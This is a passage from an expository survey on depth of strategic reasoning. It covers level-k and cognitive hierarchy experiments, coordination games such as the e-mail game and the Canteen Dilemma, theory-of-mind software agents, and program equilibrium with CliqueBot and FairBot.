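A single guess of 33 could come from level-1 reasoning or from a liking for the number, so experimenters had to watch the same person play several games to tell which. Stahl and Wilson did this with 40 people and a series of three-action games. According to Crawford and colleagues, Stahl and Wilson's 1994 analysis could assign 35 of the 40 to a type with at least 90% confidence: 18 at level 2, eight at level 1 and nine who played the equilibrium with some noise. In 1995 Stahl and Wilson analysed a similar experiment but added more types, including a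 "worldly" player who best-responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time they classed 17 people as worldly and only one as level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type fits the data too flexibly. Either way, the number of people classed as level 2 depended heavily on which other types the researchers included.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed games in which a player's guesses alone would almost identify the rule she used to choose them. In their main treatments, 88 people each played 16 games with anonymous partners and saw no results between games. Each player had a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earned more the closer her guess came to her target times her partner's guess.

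In one game, the first player may guess from 300 to 500 and has a target of 0.7, while the second may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 1.5. At level 1, the first player expects her partner to guess the middle of his range, 500, so she guesses 350. At level 2, she expects a level-1 partner, who guesses 1.5 × 400 = 600, so she guesses 420. At level 3, she expects her partner to guess 525, so she guesses 367.5. Her equilibrium guess is 500, and reaching it takes 22 rounds of ruling out bad guesses. The level-3 guess is further from equilibrium than the level-2 guess, so an extra step of reasoning does not always bring a player closer.

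Of the 88 players, 43 guessed exactly what one rule predicted in at least seven of their 16 games, which few people would do by accident because each game allowed hundreds of guesses. Of these, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. Statistical estimates divided the other 45, who matched less closely, among the same rules in roughly the same proportions. However, a stricter test left 33 of the 88 unclassified, mostly because their guesses showed no clear pattern.

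In Nagel's games, a player who rules out bad guesses for a few rounds, and then best-responds to a random choice among the rest, picks the same numbers as a level-*k* player. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games, the two rules lead to different guesses, so the experiment could also show which rule people use. Few if any players followed the elimination rule. Most players whose rule could be identified started from a naive picture of their partner and best-responded from there.

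Rubinstein, who had doubted that anyone would carry out the induction in his e-mail game, later measured people's depth of reasoning. In *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on. Asking for 19 is also the best response to a random request, paying 21 on average, so the levels above 0 are the same whether level 0 is assumed to ask for 20 or to choose at random.

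Each step of reasoning in this game is about as easy as a step can be, so the game is a good test of how many steps people will take. In equilibrium, players randomise so that every request from 15 to 20 pays 20 shekels on average. They ask for 20 shekels 5% of the time, 19 10%, 18 15%, 17 20%, and 16 and 15 25% each, so half of all requests should be four or five steps below 20. Arad and Rubinstein found that almost all their subjects showed at most three steps. Making the level-0 request more attractive did not increase the depth of reasoning.

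Terri Kneeland's ring games, published in 2015 in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, need no assumption about level 0. Four players sit in a ring, and each one's payoff depends on her own action and that of the next player. The fourth player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland compared two games that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs. The third player has reason to change her action from one game to the other only if she thinks about what the fourth will do, and the second only if she thinks about what the third expects of the fourth. Each subject played in every position. Kneeland classified 93% of subjects as rational, 71% as also believing that others are rational, 44% as going one order further and 22% as going at least one order beyond that.

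These steps are orders of belief in other people's rationality, so Kneeland's percentages are not directly comparable with level-*k* shares. They do show that a fair number of people can follow a chain with four links. This may be partly because the chain ends with someone whose best action is obvious, whereas a player in a guessing game has to decide what an unreasoning person would do.

### The average number of steps

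Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game data. The median estimate was 1.3 and the mean was 1.6, but estimates varied widely between populations. The table gives estimates for some of the populations that played with a multiplier of two-thirds.

| Players | Number | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
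| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Economists with doctorates | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who sent in entries | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Even the game theorists were far from 0 on average, and a player who knew she was facing them should have guessed about 13.

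Camerer and colleagues chose each τ to reproduce the group's average guess, so the last column largely repeats the one before it. The same values also predicted the spread of guesses fairly well, which is a better check. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median τ was 1.55, and the middle half fell between about 1 and 2.2. The model fitted better than Nash equilibrium in every data set. The researchers suggested a τ of 1.5 as a default for predicting behaviour in new games.

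But Crawford (2024) observes in *Strategic Thinking* that a τ of 1.5 puts 22% of the population at level 0, whereas level-*k* estimates that treat errors separately usually put almost nobody there. The Poisson model has no other way to account for mistakes, so some of its level-0 players are probably people who reasoned a step or two and then made an error. Crawford judges that the two models fit about equally well overall, and both put most people at one to three steps.

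### Where the reasoning starts

A depth measured in steps depends on where the researcher starts counting. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 33 is one step from 50, two steps from 75 and zero steps from 33. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, note that if modellers may choose any level-0 behaviour, the model rules nothing out. They could set level 0 to whatever people did and fit the data perfectly.

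Liu and Ziegler prove a stronger version of this. They assume only that each player believes the others are at lower levels, which all level-*k* models share, and they allow any starting point. Their model can then explain an action exactly when it is a best response to some belief. This holds for high levels as well as low ones, so an experimenter who doesn't fix the starting point cannot tell a level-5 player from a level-1 player by their actions.

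Researchers define level 0 differently for different kinds of game. In hide-and-seek games with labelled locations, they assume that level-0 players favour the conspicuous labels, and in games with messages, they assume that level-0 players tell the truth. These are reasonable guesses about how people begin, but each gives the modeller some freedom to fit the results.

For plain number games, the evidence for a random level 0 is fairly good. Nagel's clusters moved with the multiplier as they would if players started from 50, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford's players could hardly have matched so many exact numbers from a different start. Crawford and colleagues also describe an experiment by Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski in which pairs of team-mates discussed a guessing game by written chat before choosing. More than half of the participants reasoned from some level-0 picture of the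 others, and most of these participants pictured the others choosing at random. But the starting points varied between people, and a researcher who assumes a common start will mistake some of that variation for differences in depth of reasoning.

### The same person in different games

If depth of reasoning is a stable trait, someone who reasons two steps in one game should reason two steps in the next, or at least stay ahead of people who reasoned one step in the first. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 students at Ohio State University. Six of their ten games came from Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and the other four were "undercutting" games. In one of these, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by choosing exactly one less than the other's number if that number is 4 or lower, or by choosing 4 if it is higher. A level-1 player chooses 4,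 level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and anyone deeper chooses 1.

| Forecasting a person's level from another game | Correct forecasts | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Between guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| From undercutting to guessing games | 27% | 29% |

Students' levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games and hardly stable across the guessing games, and their levels in one family of games were unrelated to their levels in the other. A student who reasoned further than another in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to fall behind in the guessing games than to stay ahead. Tests of general intelligence, short-term memory and the ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes mostly did not predict students' levels.

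The guessing games also cast doubt on whether the students were best-responding at all. Only 14% of their guesses matched a rule exactly, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the partner did, very few students chose it. They also warn that the usual statistical method would classify random guesses as level 1 more often than anything else, because level 1 allows larger deviations than the higher levels.

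Georganas and colleagues attribute the gap between the two experiments to preparation. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and made people pass a test on finding best responses before they began. Crawford and colleagues reply that the test taught nobody a decision rule, so the levels reflect the players' own thinking. Both points can be true, because people who have just practised finding best responses may be more likely to reason that way, even if nobody has told them how many steps to take. On that reading, level-*k* reasoning is one of several methods people use, and the way an experimenter presents a game affects which one they choose.

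This result weakens predictions about individuals more than predictions about groups. The mix of levels barely changed from one undercutting game to the next, but it was unstable across the guessing games, where the share of students classed as level 0 ranged from under 1% to 43%.

### Ability, beliefs and effort

Crawford and colleagues think people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to go no higher, not because they can't reason further, though the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. Nagel's results fit this view, since a player who could reason to any depth and correctly predicted the others' guesses would have guessed about 25 and looked like a level 2 player.

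Experimenters can vary how far people expect their opponents to reason. Georganas and colleagues had each student play against a random opponent, against the student with the best test scores, and against the student with the worst. Some students changed their choices against the stronger opponent, as they would if they were adjusting to that expectation. Neither a student's own test scores nor their measured level predicted whether they would adjust.

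People's stated beliefs can imply more steps of reasoning than their choices do. Crawford and colleagues report an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker in which people played 14 games and also stated what they expected their partners to do. Most stated the beliefs of a level-2 player, who expects a level-1 partner, but acted like level-1 players. Camerer and colleagues mention that the number of steps sometimes rises when people have to state their beliefs, which suggests that they could have thought further but had not bothered to.

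Alaoui and Penta (2013), in *Strategic Thinking and Value of Reasoning*, add the effort of reasoning to level-k theory. A player who has done *k* − 1 steps takes the next one if and only if its cost *c*(*k*) is no greater than its value *W*(*k*). The value depends on how much money a better choice could bring, and the cost depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about. Alaoui and Penta don't assume that anyone makes this comparison consciously. A player can't know what the next step would reveal before taking it, so *W*(*k*) is the value she places on thinking further, and she may be wrong.

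This account fits several of the laboratory results. Camerer and colleagues found that τ roughly doubled in one guessing game when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person per round. It was higher among people with mathematical training, who presumably find each step easier, and lower in games where players must also work out what another player's move reveals about that player's private information. Alaoui and Penta applied the model to five games in which people play close to equilibrium with some payoffs and far from it with others. With one adjustable parameter, the model closely matched the observed choices.

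The model can also accommodate people whose level changes from game to game, but here it explains less than it seems to. It predicts that higher stakes will not reduce depth between games that are equally hard to think about, but it does not specify which games those are. Someone could always explain Georganas and colleagues' results by supposing that undercutting is easy for some students and guessing is easy for others, and there would be no way to check this without an independent measure of difficulty.

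Liu and Ziegler's more recent theory separates ability from belief. In their theory, everyone may be able to reason without limit, and a player's level describes only what she believes about the levels of others. They show that a player needs at least *k* orders of reasoning about the other player to reach the level-*k* choice by reasoning. If the researcher has the starting point right and the player did not reach her choice by luck, her observed level is therefore a minimum for her depth, and she may be able to reason further. The one to three steps that experimenters usually find are how far people go when they face strangers in an unfamiliar game, and some of those who guessed 22 could probably have explained why the equilibrium is 0.

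## Coordination among agents of limited depth, 1993 to the present

People usually stop after one to three steps of reasoning in laboratory games. If good coordination required more steps, people who reason further should coordinate better. The joint attack is a simple test of this, because one can work out what a general at each level of reasoning would do.

### Why extra levels leave the choice unchanged

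If a level-0 general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack, attacking has an average payoff of −0.5 for a level-1 general, so he and every general at a higher level stay out. The result is the same in the cognitive hierarchy model, where a level-2 general expects a mixture of coin-tossers and generals who stay out, which makes attacking even less attractive than at level 1.

If the reward for a joint attack rises from 1 to 3, a level-1 general expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 from attacking, so he attacks, and so does everyone above him. More generally, if a joint attack yields *M* and attacking alone loses *L*, every general at level 1 or above attacks when *M* is greater than *L* and stays out when *M* is smaller. Game theorists call the action that does better against a coin-tosser risk-dominant. The joint attack is efficient whenever *M* is positive, but level-*k* players find it only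 when attacking is also risk-dominant, and then one step of reasoning is enough.

The loss can be small or large. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) uses a version of the Stag Hunt, a game with the same structure. If both players take the risky action, each gets 9, but a player who takes it alone gets 0. The safe action pays 8 if the other player takes the risky one and 7 if not. Against a player who chooses by coin toss, the risky action is worth 4.5 on average and the safe one 7.5, so players at every level above 0 play safe and get 7 each instead of 9.

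When players prefer different equilibria, extra levels do change their choices but don't help them coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to be together but each prefers a different place. If one insists and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. Against a coin-tosser, insisting is worth 1.5 on average and yielding 0.5, so level 1 insists, level 2 yields in response, level 3 insists, and so on. Two players therefore coordinate only if one has an odd level and the other an even one. Levels 7 and 8 do no better together than levels 1 and 2, and two level-7 players get nothing, just like two level-1 players.

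### The e-mail game with limited reasoners

In Rubinstein's e-mail game, generals with unlimited depth never attack, however many messages arrive. Strzalecki studied generals with limited depth, first assuming that level 0 always attacks.

A level-1 first general then attacks whenever he knows that the enemy is weak. A level-1 second general attacks if he has received a message and otherwise stays out, because the enemy is probably strong. If a level-2 first general has had no reply, his message probably failed, and a level-1 partner who received no message will stay out. So if he is sure that his partner is at level 1, he waits for a reply before attacking. A level-3 second general who expects a level-2 partner hesitates for the same reason one message later, and the pattern continues at higher levels.

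Strzalecki proves that this hesitation grows slowly. If level 0 always attacks, a first general at level *k* attacks once his computer has sent more than *k*/2 messages, and a second general once his has sent more than (*k* − 1)/2. This holds whatever they believe about the mix of levels below them. A level-10 first general, for example, attacks by the sixth message. In any population with a fixed mix of levels, the probability that a general attacks therefore approaches 1 as the messages accumulate.

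In the level-*k* model, however, the number of messages needed keeps rising with *k*, so no single number is enough for everyone. The number needed stops rising if generals at high levels think their partner may reason much less deeply than they do. Suppose the first general has had no reply, and gives probability *q* to his partner being someone who would stay out without his message. His message failed with probability 1/(2 − ε), so the chance that his partner attacks is 1 − *q*/(2 − ε). He needs this chance to be above two-thirds, so *q* must be below (2 − ε)/3, or about 0.66 when ε is 1%.

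Strzalecki's main theorem extends this to all levels. It requires that in any rising sequence of levels, some level's players all assign a probability below (2 − ε)/3 to their partner being at or above the previous level in the sequence. Players must not become ever more certain, as their level rises, that their partner is only slightly below their own level. If beliefs satisfy this condition and level 0 attacks, the model has an equilibrium in which generals of every level attack after some finite number of messages. The level-*k* model violates the condition. The cognitive hierarchy model satisfies it, and with an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning and a message failure rate of 1%, generals at every level attack once the first message and one confirmation have arrived.

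The theorem also allows for generals who reason without limit. If they make up less than a third of the population and know their share, they too attack after enough messages, because they expect to meet a bounded general more than two-thirds of the time. Beliefs about the partner's depth therefore matter more in this model than depth itself. A general who becomes able to reason further but keeps the same beliefs about his partner acts as he did before.

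Limited depth allows a coordinated attack only if level 0's behaviour gives the generals a reason to expect one. If level 0 always stays out, so does every other level, and this bad equilibrium survives any number of messages. For the good equilibrium, it is enough that level 0 attacks after some number of messages, however large, or attacks at random with a probability above two-thirds. But a level 0 that tosses a coin, the usual assumption in laboratory work, again leads every level to stay out. Strzalecki notes that with some payoffs a coin-tossing level 0 does lead to attacks, while unlimited reasoners still never attack. The loss from a failed attack must then lie between (1 − ε)*M* and *M*, a range only 1% of *M* wide when ε is 1%.

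Limiting players' beliefs has different effects from limiting their best-response steps. In *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, Kets (2014) models a player of depth 2, for example, as someone who can form beliefs about others' beliefs about the world, but no beliefs of a higher order. Such players can still be in equilibrium with each other, and lose only the equilibria in which someone's action depends on beliefs of a higher order than the players can hold.

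### People in games of nearly common knowledge

Strzalecki compares his theorem with a laboratory e-mail game that Colin Camerer described in 2003. Subjects played repeatedly with randomly changing partners, and the experimenters capped the number of messages. In the early rounds almost everyone attacked, including everyone who had seen six or more messages. But the number of messages people wanted before attacking rose with experience and eventually exceeded the cap, so joint attacks stopped.

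Perhaps the subjects learned that others were more cautious than they had thought, or perhaps they reasoned further as the game became familiar. Either way, experience hurt them, because repetition brought them close to the equilibrium, as it did in Nagel's guessing game, and in this game the equilibrium is the worse outcome. The cap also makes the game formally different from Rubinstein's, so it is not an exact test of either theory.

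In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet tested whether people can tell several orders of mutual knowledge from common knowledge. In their "Canteen Dilemma", two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. They do best by meeting in the canteen for coffee if both arrive before 9:00, and by going to their offices otherwise.

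Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that her colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for coffee. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time for coffee, but her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and not know that they both do. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one order of mutual knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough to give them common knowledge that both have time. They can be sure of going to the same place only if both go to the office every day, even when one of them arrives at 8:10.

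The researchers recruited 680 people online and gave each $10, from which they deducted penalties over ten rounds. The players also stated how sure they were that their colleague would make the same choice. For a fully confident player, meeting in the canteen cost one cent, going to the offices cost two cents, and being separated cost $9.21. Two fully confident players who always went to their offices would have kept $9.80 each. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left.

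In these games and two unpaid versions with 122 students, about 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. Almost half of the pairs that included an 8:50 arrival were separated. Players became somewhat less confident after a failure but hardly changed their choices. Afterwards, they were asked what time it would be safe to go to the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that there is no such time.

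If a level-0 player goes to the canteen whenever she has time, a level-1 player chooses the office from 8:50 on and a level-2 player from 8:40 on. By this measure, about half of the players took at least one step of reasoning and about a tenth took two. Bolander and colleagues think that people treat a few orders of mutual knowledge as if they were common knowledge. In line with this, 89% of players said that an 8:10 arrival made it "common knowledge" that both had time, though many may have meant the term in its everyday sense. The researchers also allow that some players understood the safe plan but doubted that their colleague would follow it.

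Shallow reasoning hurt the players because the penalty for separation was so large. If both players go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00, they have coffee in four out of six equally likely cases and are separated in one. If both stick to this plan, it beats always going to the office on average as long as coffee is worth more than a quarter of the penalty for separation. In the experiment, coffee was worth about one nine-hundredth of the penalty. So the result supports the claim that guaranteed coordination needs common knowledge, and shows that people often fail to notice when they lack it. It doesn't show that they would do badly at ordinary stakes.

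### Focal points and reasoning as a team

Schelling proposed that people solve the department-store problem by looking for a focal point, a solution that stands out to both of them. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) defines a focal point as an equilibrium that a player has in mind from the start and that further thought only confirms. If both players have the same focal point in mind, they coordinate at any depth of reasoning.

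A level-*k* model in which level 0 chooses at random cannot explain how people coordinate by picking something conspicuous. If two people win a prize for naming the same date, every date is equally good against a random partner, so level 1 has no reason to prefer one. The model can explain their success if it assumes that level 0 favours conspicuous answers, because every higher level then picks them too. But that assumption alone then explains the coordination, and the steps of reasoning add nothing.

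A shared culture can supply a focal point, but people who wrongly believe they share one can fail to coordinate. Alaoui and colleagues imagine a British driver and an American driver who approach each other without knowing each other's nationality. Each has a firm rule about which side to take, and they collide. More reasoning of the same kind would not help them, because each would still choose her own rule after every further step.

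In another explanation, team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other will do?" and then does her part. In the joint attack, the generals compare the four outcomes, see that attacking together is best for both, and attack. Neither begins by predicting the other, so there is no regress. In 2010 Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues published two experiments that compared team reasoning with the cognitive hierarchy as explanations of focal points. One supported team reasoning and the other the cognitive hierarchy, and they concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

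Team reasoning doesn't determine which joint plan to follow when several are equally good. In virtual bargaining, a theory developed by Nick Chater and others, people imagine what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and then act on that agreement. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which players also watch each other to find out which agreement is in force.

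Pairs of strangers played 30 rounds of a game in which each could press a button. On average, if exactly one player pressed, the presser got 7 points and the other got 3. If neither pressed, each got 1, and if both pressed, each got 0. One player was red and the other blue, and before each round both saw the roll of a die with red, blue and yellow faces. They could tacitly agree to press only on their own colour, to press only on the other's colour, or to take turns. If exactly one player presses each round and the two split that role equally, each averages 5 points a round, compared with 2.33 in the equilibrium where both randomise.

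If level-0 players toss a coin, level-*k* players at all higher levels ignore the die. Pressing is worth 3.5 against a coin-tosser and not pressing is worth 2, so odd levels always press, even levels above 0 never do, and two players at the same higher level never get the large bonus. Le Pargneux and colleagues' own model contains no nested beliefs. It counts how often the partner has pressed on each colour and on odd and even rounds, and makes a player less likely to press in the kinds of round in which her partner usually does.

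In the first experiment, this model reproduced 67% of the choices of 118 people, compared with 61.5% for a simple model in which people repeat whatever has paid off. But it was the best model for only 36 of them, or 24 under a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily. The researchers did not compare it with a level-*k* model. Their results show that some people coordinate by tracking a partner's habits, but can't establish that those people imagine a negotiation.

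### Messages before play

The e-mail generals could not choose what their computers sent. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, players who can state their intentions need very little depth to reach the efficient outcome. Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. Without this assumption, messages would have no effect in the model.

Suppose one player in the Stag Hunt described above can announce what she will do. A level-0 sender picks an action at random and announces it truthfully, so a level-1 receiver believes what he hears and matches it. A level-1 sender thinks her partner is choosing at random, so she chooses the safe action and announces it. A level-2 sender expects a receiver who believes her, so she announces the risky action and takes it. A level-2 receiver expects a level-1 sender to announce the safe action, so when he hears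 the risky one, he attributes it to a truthful level-0 sender and takes the risky action too. If both players are at level 2 or higher, they always reach the efficient outcome, and higher levels don't change the result.

Robert Aumann had objected that such an announcement should not influence the partner. A sender would announce the risky action even if she planned to play safe, because playing safe earns her 8 instead of 7 if her partner takes the risk. Experiments show that people respond to the announcement anyway. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 1992 study by Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which one-way messages made people more willing to take the risk and two-way messages had a larger effect. In a 2000 study by Gary Charness, one-way messages were enough for substantial coordination on the efficient outcome. These results also count against team reasoning as a complete explanation,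 because people who all reasoned as a team would have chosen the efficient outcome without messages.

Shallow reasoning can even explain why messages are useful where standard theory implies they are unnecessary. In another of Ellingsen and Östling's games, the first player can play safe and get 10, or trust the second player and get 11 if she chooses well and 0 if she doesn't. Choosing well is always better for her, so a first player who was certain she was rational would trust her without any message. A level-1 first player thinks she may choose at random, so expects only 5.5 from trusting her and plays safe unless she promises to choose well.

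Messages don't help in every game. They leave the average payoff unchanged in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Battle of the Sexes, a one-way message leads both players to the outcome the sender prefers. In some versions of Chicken, where both players do fairly well if both yield, messages can lower average payoffs by encouraging one player not to yield. Two-way messages can also create confusion in the Stag Hunt, where two level-1 players each send a random message and follow the other's, so their actions mismatch half the time.

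### Who yields

Alaoui and colleagues propose that beliefs about who is the more sophisticated reasoner can determine the outcome of the Battle of the Sexes when players have no messages or focal point and seem to have only luck to rely on. In their version, two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go together, each gets *x* (more than 50) at her favourite and 50 at the other. If they go separately, they get nothing.

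A player's thoughts move back and forth between the two concerts, and she stops when another step would take more effort than it seems to be worth. Further thought might lead her to a plan worth *x* if she currently favours yielding, but could gain her at most 50 if she currently favours insisting. So when *x* is large enough, she stops at a point where she means to insist, and expects the same of her partner.

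If both players agree that one of them is more sophisticated, she believes she has thought further than her partner. She expects him to have stopped at his own favourite, so she yields. The player considered less sophisticated cannot reason past his own stopping point, so he insists, and they coordinate on his favourite. If they consider each other equally sophisticated, both insist and both get nothing. Their beliefs about who is more sophisticated can be wrong, as long as they agree.

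Alaoui and colleagues tested this by giving people a test of strategic sophistication and labelling them by their scores. High scorers yielded more often to low scorers than to other high scorers, and the difference was greater when *x* was 70 than when it was 51. Low scorers played much the same way against both groups. Pairs with different labels coordinated more often than pairs with the same label, and the extra coordination was on the low scorer's preferred outcome.

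The labels might have served as a focal point, or low scorers might have gained an advantage by seeming to commit themselves first. To test these explanations, the researchers changed the payoffs for failing to meet so that their theory predicted the opposite, that high scorers would yield less to low scorers than to each other. The results again fitted the theory. However, the theory assumes that each player settles on a single prediction about the other. The researchers acknowledge that if players always allowed some chance that the other would yield, both would insist when *x* was very large, whatever their labels.

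### What each added order gains

In experiments on people, depth of modelling is hard to separate from the other ways people differ. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij therefore built software agents that differ only in their order of theory of mind. A ToM-0 agent learns from what its partner has done. A ToM-1 agent also calculates what it would do in its partner's place if it were a ToM-0 agent, and each further order adds one more model of the partner. An agent can fall back on a lower order if that predicts its partner better.

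In competitive games, modelling an opponent beyond the second order adds little. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had agents play repeated rock-paper-scissors, two five-action variants of it, and a bidding game. ToM-1 agents generally beat ToM-0 agents, and ToM-2 agents generally beat ToM-1 agents. ToM-3 agents had only a small advantage over ToM-2 agents, and a fourth order added almost nothing. The researchers included the five-action games in case three actions left too little for a deep reasoner to predict, but the third-order advantage remained small.

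Results are less uniform in negotiation, which mixes competition with cooperation. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found that first-order and second-order theory of mind both led to better trades, with diminishing returns beyond the second order. In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), first-order theory of mind helped little, but second-order theory of mind helped greatly because it let agents reason about how their offers would reveal their interests.

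People who played against these agents often matched their depth. In the 2017 negotiations, they used second-order reasoning when their trading partner was also capable of it. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had people play the Mod game, an extension of rock-paper-scissors in which a player scores by choosing the number just above someone else's. People who knew they were facing ToM-2 or ToM-3 agents used up to fourth-order reasoning. People are therefore not limited to the one to three steps they take against strangers.

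Pure cooperation gave the most surprising results. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij put two agents on a three-by-three grid, each with a token to move. Only the Sender knows where both tokens should finish. It moves first, and its path is the only message the Receiver gets. Both then learn whether they succeeded, but after a failure the Receiver never learns where it should have gone. The table gives the average number of failures before a pair had succeeded with every arrangement of targets. In one version, Senders prefer the shortest path to their own target, and in the other they prefer short paths that also cross the Receiver's target, as human players usually do.

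| Sender | Receiver | Failures: shortest path | Failures: path crosses Receiver's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | ToM-0 | 771 | 776 |
| ToM-0 | ToM-1 | 49 | 7 |
| ToM-0 | ToM-2 | 290 | 109 |
| ToM-1 | ToM-0 | 221 | 225 |
| ToM-1 | ToM-1 | 139 | 85 |
| ToM-1 | ToM-2 | 108 | 13 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-0 | 258 | 249 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-1 | 52 | 0 |
| ToM-2 | ToM-2 | 144 | 0 |

Two ToM-0 agents do worse than chance because they draw opposite conclusions from a failure. If the Receiver goes to the wrong tile, the Sender concludes that this path sends the Receiver to that tile, while the Receiver concludes that the path means any tile except that one. A ToM-1 Receiver works out what the Sender has concluded and acts accordingly, which cuts failures from 771 to 49. If the Sender is also ToM-1, it adjusts for a ToM-0 Receiver even though the Receiver is ToM-1, and failures rise to 139. When Senders prefer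 the shortest path, no deeper pair does better than a ToM-0 Sender with a ToM-1 Receiver.

The preference for crossing the Receiver's target does not help a ToM-0 Receiver, which cannot consider why the Sender chose a path. A ToM-1 Receiver can, and it fails only seven times when paired with a ToM-0 Sender. A ToM-2 Sender picks a path that a ToM-1 Receiver can interpret in only one way, so the pair never fails, even with arrangements and paths new to both agents. Human pairs succeed in more than 95% of comparable trials.

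## Programs that match or prove things about each other, 1984 to 2023

De Weerd and colleagues' agents had to learn each other's habits by trial and error. The programs in a program game start with better evidence, because they can read each other's code before choosing actions for their players. If no player could do better by submitting a different program, the programs form a program equilibrium.

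*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s. Ken Binmore imagined players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, though he still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced their result in 2004 and studied program equilibrium in general.

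### Cooperating with an exact copy

McAfee and Howard's program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, compares its opponent's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ at all. (A standard programming technique called quining lets a program refer to its own text.)

With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it and she gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Defecting would still give a player a higher payoff if her opponent's action were fixed, but here changing her program also changes what her opponent's program does.

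Each CliqueBot compares the other's source code with its own in a single pass through the text. It predicts nothing and takes no nested steps of knowledge, best response, simulation or learning. So programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a social dilemma without any mutual modelling.

Tennenholtz generalised this result into a folk theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states that a set of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them in the original game by randomising independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least her minimax payoff, the lowest the others can hold her to when she responds optimally. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always defect. To sustain any such payoffs,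 the players submit programs that check for the expected code, follow an agreed strategy if they find it, and punish any mismatch.

Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish running. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) extended the model to general programs by reducing players' payoffs the longer their programs run. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) describes an older folk theorem, in which patient players can sustain a similar range of payoffs by playing the same game repeatedly. Players who can read each other's code can sustain these payoffs in a single game.

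However, the folk theorem gives no reason to expect mutual cooperation rather than another equilibrium. Suppose that the first player's program always cooperates with the expected opponent, and the second player's cooperates half the time. The first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. Both payoffs are above 1, so this unequal outcome can also be sustained in equilibrium, as can mutual defection. Program games thus turn a social dilemma into a problem of equilibrium selection, which matching code doesn't solve.

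The players also have to choose the same text. If one CliqueBot contains an extra space, both programs defect. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer then has to do all the reasoning in advance about whom to trust. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants used a looser test, cooperating with any opponent whose code contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A defector could include the same string, and Filan doubts that the strategy quite makes sense, but he thinks such simple tricks can be better than nothing when computation is limited.

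### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so it tests the opponent's behaviour instead of its text. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms can also prove statements about what programs do. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

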